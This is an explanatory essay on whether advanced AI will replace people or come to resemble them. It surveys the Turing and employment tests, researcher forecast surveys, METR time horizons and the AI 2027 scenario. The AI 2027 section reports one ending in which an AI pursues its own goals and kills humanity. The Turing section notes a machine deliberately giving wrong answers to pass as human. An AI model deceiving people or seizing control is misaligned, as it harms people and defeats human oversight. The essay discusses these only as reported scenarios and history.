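# Whether advanced AI will replace human workers and decision-makers or become more like people

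## What it means to replace people and what it means to resemble them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies have all named it as their goal, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term from jasmi.news. Arguments about what would happen if they succeeded usually involve whether AI will replace people in their jobs and decisions, and whether it will come to resemble people in how it learns, works and behaves.

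Whether AI will replace people is a separate question from whether it will resemble them, though it is easy to treat an answer to one as an answer to both. A machine can do a person's job without being much like a person, as a dishwasher does when it replaces a kitchen porter. It can also be very like a person in some respect without putting anyone out of work. So an expert's prediction that AI will never think as people do is not a prediction about employment.

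Economists call a machine a substitute if it does a job in place of a person, and a complement if it makes the person's work more valuable. The same machine can be both. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that this is common, because automating some tasks raises the value of the tasks that only the worker can supply. A machine replaces a person in a decision when it makes the final choice. Software that suggests prices to a shop manager complements the manager, but software that sets the prices has replaced the manager in that decision, even if the shop keeps its whole staff.

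### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of machine intelligence measures how closely a machine resembles a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which by sending them typed questions, so that looks and voices don't affect the result. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper the machine plays opposite a man, and this is the version most people now know as the Turing test.

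Turing took imitation literally, as one of his sample questions shows. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but some pages later he explains that a machine programmed for the game would get sums wrong on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would give it away. Those deliberate mistakes would make the machine unsuitable for work in an accounts department.

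Turing recognized that his imitation game might be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass as a machine would fail at once because he is slow and bad at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass as a man even if it does something that deserves the name of thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. That seems right, but it only covers machines that pass. A machine may fail because it is stupid or because it is too quick and too accurate, and the game provides no way to tell which.

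Scholars also disagree about whether Turing meant anyone to run the imitation game. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, reads it as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do in principle. He blames the later chatbot contests on Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1966 program ELIZA relied on scripted prompts. Gonçalves also holds that language models now pass the test. On either reading, the game is about whether a machine can answer as a person would, which is a separate question from whether anyone would hire it.

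### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is measured as the fraction of jobs on a list that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). They include paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that human-level AI could hardly mean anything else, since humans do all of these jobs.

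*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI, notes that Nilsson's test first required programs to perform the jobs and later required only that they be able to automate them. Part of his reason was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The change matters because the revised test measures what machines could take over, while what employers actually hand over depends on prices, law, habit and what customers will accept.

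MIRI suggested running this test by listing economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and seeing how many the machine passes. MIRI admitted this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass them all, but still ranked it as apparently the hardest of four tests for AGI. The others were fooling half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and earning a university degree.

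Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out a weakness of exams of this kind. Their designers wanted to tell people apart, so they assumed that every test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a paralegal exam can presumably also notice that a client is upset, but we can't presume this of a machine. Davis adds that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did before. Autor gives the example of the mass-produced car, which drastically cut demand for many occupations connected with horses, though no machine had to learn to shoe one. A job can therefore disappear without any machine being able to do it, and Nilsson's fraction would not capture such losses.

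Others have since proposed similar tests. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, wanted to measure what an AI can do in the world instead of how it appears. Tests of ability and tests of appearance sometimes overlap. Part of what a marriage counselor sells may be the company of another human being, so a machine might have to pass something like Turing's test to pass Nilsson's in that job.

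### Three senses of "human-like"

"Human-like" is harder to define than "replace". Turing listed things that sceptics said no machine would do, such as enjoying strawberries and cream. His list also included making mistakes, learning from experience, and having as much diversity of behaviour as a man, and these three match what people now tend to mean by "human-like".

**Human errors and biases.** A machine is human-like in this sense if its responses match people's, including their mistakes. If people miss one question in ten and a machine misses a different one, it gets the same score without behaving like them. The errors of interest here are what Turing called "errors of conclusion", where a machine that is working properly reaches a false conclusion, for instance by generalising from too few cases. He distinguished these from "errors of functioning", which come from a fault in the machine.

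Gonçalves argues that a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, which rules out a machine whose errors were put in by hand. He can cite a 1951 lecture in which Turing called rigging a machine's education a gross form of cheating. This reading is hard to square with the 1950 passage on deliberate mistakes, which is explicitly about a machine programmed to play the game. Turing recognized the tension, and near the end of the 1950 paper he suggests that a machine that learns will be fallible naturally, without special coaching, and asks the reader to reconcile this with the earlier passage.

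Language models have made the difference between replacing people and resembling them a practical matter. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict how a passage of text continues. People wrote most of that text, so a good prediction has to reproduce their misspellings and bad arguments along with the rest. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant or into a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Post-training generally rewards correct or useful answers, and there is no obvious reason why those should be the answers a typical person would give.

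**Learning from experience.** Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people working at that rate might write a program for the imitation game in fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment and partly by instructions in a language. The question today is whether a system keeps improving after its developers release it, as an employee improves over the first months in a job. Researchers call this continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that AI will not replace most workers without it.

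A person can cook, argue, read a map and learn a new card game. Turing thought that machines lacked this variety only because they lacked storage. MIRI's essay suggests that they lack more than that. It imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most others. Such a system might cover many tasks and still be unable to apply what it had learned in one area to another, or to handle a problem that nobody had planned for.

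Breadth is the sense of "human-like" closest to AGI. A system could match people across most cognitive tasks without making their characteristic mistakes or learning the way they do. "Human-level" describes what such a system can do, but calling it "human-like" without saying in which sense would be misleading.

### The grid

Putting replacement and resemblance together gives four cases.

| | Unlike people | Like people |
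|---|---|---|
| **Replaces them** | A knitting frame that takes over the work of textile craftsmen | A machine that learns a job as a new employee does, and then holds it |
| **Does not replace them** | A desk calculator beside a clerk | A model that imitates people's choices for psychological research |

Gonçalves presents the knitting frame as an early case of imitation, because ordinary buyers could not tell its cloth from handmade cloth. The cloth was an imitation, but the frame itself made no human errors, learned nothing and could only knit, so it belongs among the machines that are unlike people.

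A machine that can fully learn a job is still hypothetical. It would have to be an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. For example, it might open the files, run the numbers, notice that a figure is missing and write to ask for it. It would also have to remember what it learned from one week to the next. Turing proposed an early version of this idea, a child machine that would be educated, and he hoped that machines would eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields".

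In Turing's 1950 paper, a "computer" is primarily a person who follows a book of rules with pencil and paper and may use a desk calculator for the multiplications. Centaur is a language model built to resemble people. Researchers trained it on people's choices in psychology experiments so that it would choose as they do.

The grid sorts uses of machines, so a machine's place in it can change with its use. If a market-research firm sent its questionnaires to a model like Centaur and stopped paying human respondents, the model would have replaced them. A machine can also affect different workers differently. Gonçalves points out that describing the knitting frame as augmenting its operator overlooks the several other workers whose livelihoods it took. He also calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and under-tested. In an Amazon warehouse, he says, it is unclear whether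 the machines augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. He has a point, though the distinction becomes less vague once one specifies whose work is at issue and which part of it. In the warehouse, for example, software may have taken over many of the decisions and left the lifting to people.

Replacement and resemblance can still be related in practice. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson grants that human-like AI could bring much higher productivity and more leisure, but he worries that machines built to resemble people will be better substitutes for them, which will reduce workers' bargaining power. Gonçalves replies that the fault lies with an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation, not with Turing's test.

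Foresight Institute's essay uses Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to argue for machines that are unlike people. In an invented example, a machine can write 100 reports or make 20 home visits in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one visit. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each visit, while the person gives up only one. Both sides therefore gain if the machine writes reports and trades the person somewhere between one and five of them for each visit. If the machine were 100 times as good as the person at both tasks, each would give up one report per visit, and neither would gain from trading. The essay concludes that we should build robots whose relative skills differ from people's.

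The arithmetic is sound, and comparative advantage shows that there will be something worth paying people to do, but it doesn't show that they could live on the pay. The machine makes a visit in three minutes, so nobody will pay a person more for an hour of visiting than three minutes of machine time costs. If machine time is cheap, that may be too little to live on. The same essay quotes the economist Robin Hanson on this prospect, in which machines do almost all jobs for less than human subsistence wages.

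### Soon or not soon

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and it can be paired with any cell of the grid. Two people who both expect machines unlike people to take over most work may differ by fifty years about when. It is also possible to agree on the decade in which AGI will arrive and disagree about whether anyone will have a job afterwards, so knowing that somebody has "short timelines" is not enough to know what they think will happen.

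Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast about resemblance, and he gave no date for when machines would compete with people across intellectual work.

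The date also depends on the definition. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and argues that businesses promising it within a few quarters usually mean something much less capable. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s, required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was made. OpenAI's mission statement describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which is close to Nilsson's test. According to press reports cited by jasmi.news, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used a figure of $100 billion in profits. A company could conceivably earn that much with a system that doesn't meet Goertzel's definition.

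Even with the definition fixed, being able to automate a job is different from automating it, a distinction that Nilsson's revision introduced. Diffusion, the economists' term for the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after it becomes available, can take decades, as it did with electricity. Two forecasters could therefore give very different dates without disagreeing, if one is predicting when AI will be able to do the jobs and the other is predicting when employment will change.

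## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters expect, and when

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has been asking AI researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. Like Nilsson's revised test, the surveys are about what machines could take over, so a machine that could do every job would count even if it worked nothing like a person. The researchers' answers put the date in the 2040s when the question is about tasks, and around the end of the century or later when it is about occupations, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks.

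### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-documented round took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They made up 15 per cent of those the team contacted.

The survey split respondents randomly into two halves. One half received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated how many years would pass before each one applied. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and put a probability on each. Someone with a settled opinion should give the same forecast either way, but the 50 per cent date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away (2040) in the first group and 34 years away (2057) in the second.

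To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. This year isn't the middle respondent's answer, although people usually call it the survey's median, and it depends partly on the shape of the fitted curves beyond the points people gave. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Tom Adamczewski had reanalysed the data and released his code, which lets others try different methods.

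The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerns full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the forecast was a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, it was a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

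| Survey taken | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 round only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. These dates and the survey's method come from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, got answers from about 10 per cent, and dropped several hundred people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to compile the list. The answers were 21 months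 old on publication, a long time in this field.

The drop between 2022 and 2023 is the most striking thing in the table, and I would be wary of it.

In both years, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a machine-learning paper. On average those dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The date when AI could do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' general sense of AI progress much more than their view of any particular task.

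### Why every job should take longer than every task

If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. If anything, full automation of labour ought to come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Autor's argument that automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable doesn't apply here, because no tasks remain.

The time that firms need to adopt the machines can't explain the later date, because the survey excludes it. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the one for occupations adds that it is enough if machines "could be built" to do the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, nevertheless treats the later date as including adoption, and describes full automation of labour as requiring "not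 just capability but also economic deployment". Both definitions also exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, so a preference for humans in such roles can't explain the gap either.

Respondents may have ignored the instruction. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions and licensing boards more than "task" does, and some people may have allowed extra time for these in their forecasts. If so, the RAND reading would be partly right about how people answered, even though it would be wrong about the question.

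Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences in wording. One is that only the people who answered about tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If the people who answered about occupations had the same expectations as the others, but allowed a one-in-five chance of a disaster that ended AI research for good, their forecast at any date would be 80 per cent of the undisturbed one. It would therefore reach 50 per cent when the undisturbed one reached 62.5 per cent. On a simple exponential curve that passes through 50 per cent in 2047 (and close to 10 per cent in 2027, as the survey's forecast does), that happens roughly in 2057. A delay until 2116 would require about a 46 per cent chance of such a disaster. The survey's actual curve probably has a longer tail, which would lower that figure,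 but the missing assumption is unlikely to explain most of the 69 years.

The order of the questions looks more important. Before people gave a date for full automation of labour, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about why midwifery, for example, will be hard to automate is likely to give a late date for all occupations. The "every task" in the HLMI question includes the hardest task in midwifery, but people who answered that question weren't asked to think of such tasks first. AI Impacts could easily test this by asking people, before they give a date for HLMI, to name the last task that machines will master.

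The way respondents gave their answers may have widened the gap further. Those who estimated probabilities for given dates usually had to look no more than 50 years ahead, but 2116 was 93 years ahead. For many of them, the late date therefore comes from extending a curve fitted to their answers beyond the dates they considered.

In the survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the question about occupations, and these appear to have been separate groups. If so, the inconsistency is between two random samples of the same profession, and no individual researcher need have contradicted himself. The inconsistency has appeared in all four surveys, so chance in the sampling doesn't explain it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, also finds it contradictory that so many respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction without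 more of them calling for "extreme" concern.

Holding a job also involves more than doing the tasks in its description. An employee decides what to do next, notices when a plan has stopped making sense, and remembers what a client said months ago. A researcher might reasonably expect machines to master every item on a job description decades before they can hold the job. But the two dates are still inconsistent, because deciding what to do next is also a task. Respondents who thought this way must have read "every task" as something like "every task one would think to list".

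The most likely explanation is therefore that the questions about particular occupations made people think of the hard cases, and that people who answered about tasks did not take "every" literally. If so, 2047 (or 2042) is a forecast of when machines will be able to do most well-defined work, not of when they will be able to replace everyone. The gap between the task and occupation forecasts is also not an estimate of how long adoption will take.

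### Other panels and other definitions

A more recent panel gives some support to this reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

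The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to drop the condition, and it makes a difference. An 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives this century, times a 50 per cent chance that it does so by 2050, comes to only 40 per cent by 2050. An even chance overall needs a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent, which falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as if they came from one person, so it is only approximate.)

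So the panel gave a later date than the 2024 AI Impacts respondents, although it had seen over a year more of AI progress and its definition doesn't require the machine to do physical work or be cheaper than a person. The definition is stricter in other ways, since it compares the machine with excellent professionals rather than with human workers in general. It also specifies occupations, percentages and prices, which makes it harder for respondents to rely on a vague idea of general competence.

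The question also asks what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this distinction before. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its first report after critics pointed out that it had presented panellists' guesses about what other people would think as ordinary probabilities.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who posts them, give much earlier dates. Grace and colleagues record that its median for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general AI, a single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, do well on a test of common-sense language understanding and on the mathematics section of an American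 college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The first general AI system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions across many subjects, and solve programming problems.

A machine could pass all of these tests without being able to hold down a job. They also mix resemblance to people (the Turing tests) with practical ability (the model car). A system that could do most office work but was always recognizable as a machine in conversation would not meet Metaculus's criteria, but might meet the Forecasting Research Institute's.

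Some researchers think AGI is already here, if it is defined loosely enough. The technology news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those who replied, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but they show disagreement about whether AGI already exists, which makes agreement on a date unlikely.

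### Why forecasters disagree

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. The review identifies three questions on which a change of mind would change a person's forecast: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will spread, and how quickly its abilities will grow once it is advanced.

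Some forecasters think larger versions of today's systems can reach AGI, and others think something essential is missing. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent said current methods are enough, and 26.2 per cent said they might be. Forecasters who think a breakthrough is needed can't extrapolate from a trend, because the timing of breakthroughs is unpredictable. This alone would lead people who agree on every fact about current systems to disagree widely about dates.

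Forecasters also disagree about how soon firms will put AI to use. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects few tasks to be worth automating within ten years. According to Portfolio, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have forecast that generative AI will assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10 per cent. Both figures count hours in which AI helps a worker, so neither directly measures how many workers AI will replace.

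**Takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If AI systems can do AI research, they may speed up their own improvement, and AI 2027 predicts that this will happen fast. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to judge the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being right. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance after thirty years. Many researchers therefore find the argument plausible but don't expect AI to far surpass people in every profession soon after HLMI.

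Researchers' expectations also seem to depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Company staff can see unreleased systems, which is a reason to give their views weight, but they also stand to gain money and reputation from fast progress. Interviews can't separate these influences, and 25 people are too few to measure either.

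Individual forecasters are also unsure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and roughly half to each expert's own uncertainty. About half the spread would therefore remain even if all the experts came to share one view.

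### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have forecast poorly. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. This eases the worry that enthusiasts filled the sample, but it also means that many of the dates are probably quick guesses.

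Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of such polls, as saying they "don't have a good track record". The article also cites 2012 research which found that, over the long term, experts' predictions about AI were no more accurate than non-experts'.

More recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, later respondents moved 15 to later dates, which suggests that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about many of them. But forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters in a tournament that began in 2022 had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts in the field 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research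 Institute (2025).

A smaller example is the 2026 panel's forecast of AI time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that it completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The forecast may still be right, but only if progress nearly stops for the remaining seven months.

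Grace and colleagues defend their surveys by arguing that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, because individual errors cancel out. This is true of independent errors, but not of errors that everyone shares, such as the effect of a question's wording. If a question makes people think of midwives, it does so for all of them, and a larger sample only measures the mistake more precisely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's findings on human extinction by pointing out that four differently worded questions got similar answers. That is a good defence of the extinction figures, but it doesn't work for the dates, which shift by 17 years or by 69 depending on the wording.

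Superforecasters, who are chosen for their forecasting skill, give nearly the same dates as AI experts. The two groups' medians on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are three years apart, so a lack of forecasting skill probably doesn't explain the experts' answer. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

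They trust the direction of change more than any date. They argue that the signal is stronger because independent methods (surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power) have all moved towards earlier arrival. The methods may be less independent than claimed, since the people who use them follow the same news and read each other's work. A forecast that keeps moving the same way is also unsatisfactory, because a forecaster who expects to say 2040 next year should say 2040 now. The AI Impacts date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since the first.

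For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a possible war, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They note that some credible forecasters, including the heads of leading AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, AGI may arrive before much of the preparation that the review recommends is complete.

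## The AI 2027 scenario: replacement through automated AI research

Anyone who expects AGI within a few years has to explain how AI could become so much more capable so quickly. The best-known explanation is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own research and the resulting systems then replace people almost everywhere else. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

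Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. They kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case, with about a one in five chance that events move even faster. *Comments on AI 2027* records the objection that a warning named after a year its authors think too early will look false just before people need it. Eli Lifland, another author, defended the precision on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but working through the details produces specific hypotheses, which are useful even if a particular one is unlikely.

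AI 2027 is so detailed that it is bound to be wrong somewhere. Its account of how automated AI research leads to replacement matters more than its dates, because that account could be right even if everything happens ten years late.

### From writing code to running governments

OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, automates coding first. Its agents write and test programs while its engineers spend more and more of their time giving instructions and checking results. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster, and Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. In March 2027 the company builds Agent-3, which codes as well as the best human engineer, and runs 200,000 copies at once. This raises the speed of research to only about four times its original pace, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still have to wait for computer chips.

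In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain then automates the rest of the research, including judging which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. AI researchers call this skill research taste. As the agents get better at it, research reaches ten times its old pace, which leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

All these figures are values of AI 2027's **AI R&D progress multiplier**, the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. At a multiplier of ten, a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes about five weeks. The multiplier excludes progress from using more chips, so AI as a whole doesn't advance ten times as fast.

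By the end of 2027, OpenBrain's systems are far better than people at intellectual work in general, and they can take over other jobs without anyone designing a separate machine for each. Officials and executives first ask the AI for advice, then gradually come to depend on it to make decisions, partly because they fear a rival country will gain an advantage if they hold back.

The story has two endings. In one, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the AI pursues its own goals and by mid-2030 has killed everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, people keep control of the AI, but Alexander notes that power then tends to go to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the American executive branch. Most people lose their say over large decisions in both endings, though in the second other people still make those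 decisions.

### What would count as automated research

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines the first milestone, the superhuman coder, as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Lifland told the Lawfare podcast that the team hypothesized that such a system would make research significantly more productive.

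The AI Futures Project now defines two of its milestones by what a leading AI company would choose, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An **Automated Coder** exists once the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A **Superhuman AI Researcher** exists once the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (**TED-AI**), is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

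A real company doesn't have to make these choices, and can keep both its engineers and its AI. A farmer might rather lose his farmhands than his tractors and still employ farmhands. So an Automated Coder could arrive while every software engineer still has a job working alongside the AI. Much the same is true of the Superhuman AI Researcher. Only TED-AI comes close to meaning that people have nothing left to contribute to office work. That makes it the most relevant milestone for replacement, but the forecasts have mostly been about the other two.

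### METR's time horizons

The first version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. METR finds out how long a skilled person takes to complete each of a set of software and research tasks. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. It measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

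In revised estimates published in January, METR (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings.

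| Doubling time | Seven doublings take | Year-long tasks, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 20 months | early 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | mid-2030 |

METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The starting point is already at that limit, so all seven doublings lie beyond what METR can reliably measure. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

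The measurements for the longest tasks were weak even before that. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. The change in doubling time alone moves the projected date when AI can complete year-long tasks by more than four months.

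Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, praised METR's care over its tasks but thought its graph rested on a flawed premise. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objects to rating a problem's difficulty by how long an expert needs for it, and then rating a machine by the length of problem it gets right half the time. The objection has some force if machines are unlike people. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers takes a person several minutes and a calculator no noticeable time, while people do some things at a glance that have been very hard for machines. Human working time puts tasks on a common scale, but tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for machines. In METR's data, though, length has predicted success well enough for a regular trend to appear over several years, which suggests that the scale means something for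 machines. The trend is for software tasks, where the scale may work unusually well.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that people had taken METR's graph as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the graph, which then showed a doubling time of seven months, provided little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post about the faster trend, lists three possibilities, at least one of which must be true: AI could exhaust these benchmarks without becoming AGI, the trend could slow in 2026 or 2027, or AGI could arrive in the late 2020s. The graph doesn't show which will happen.

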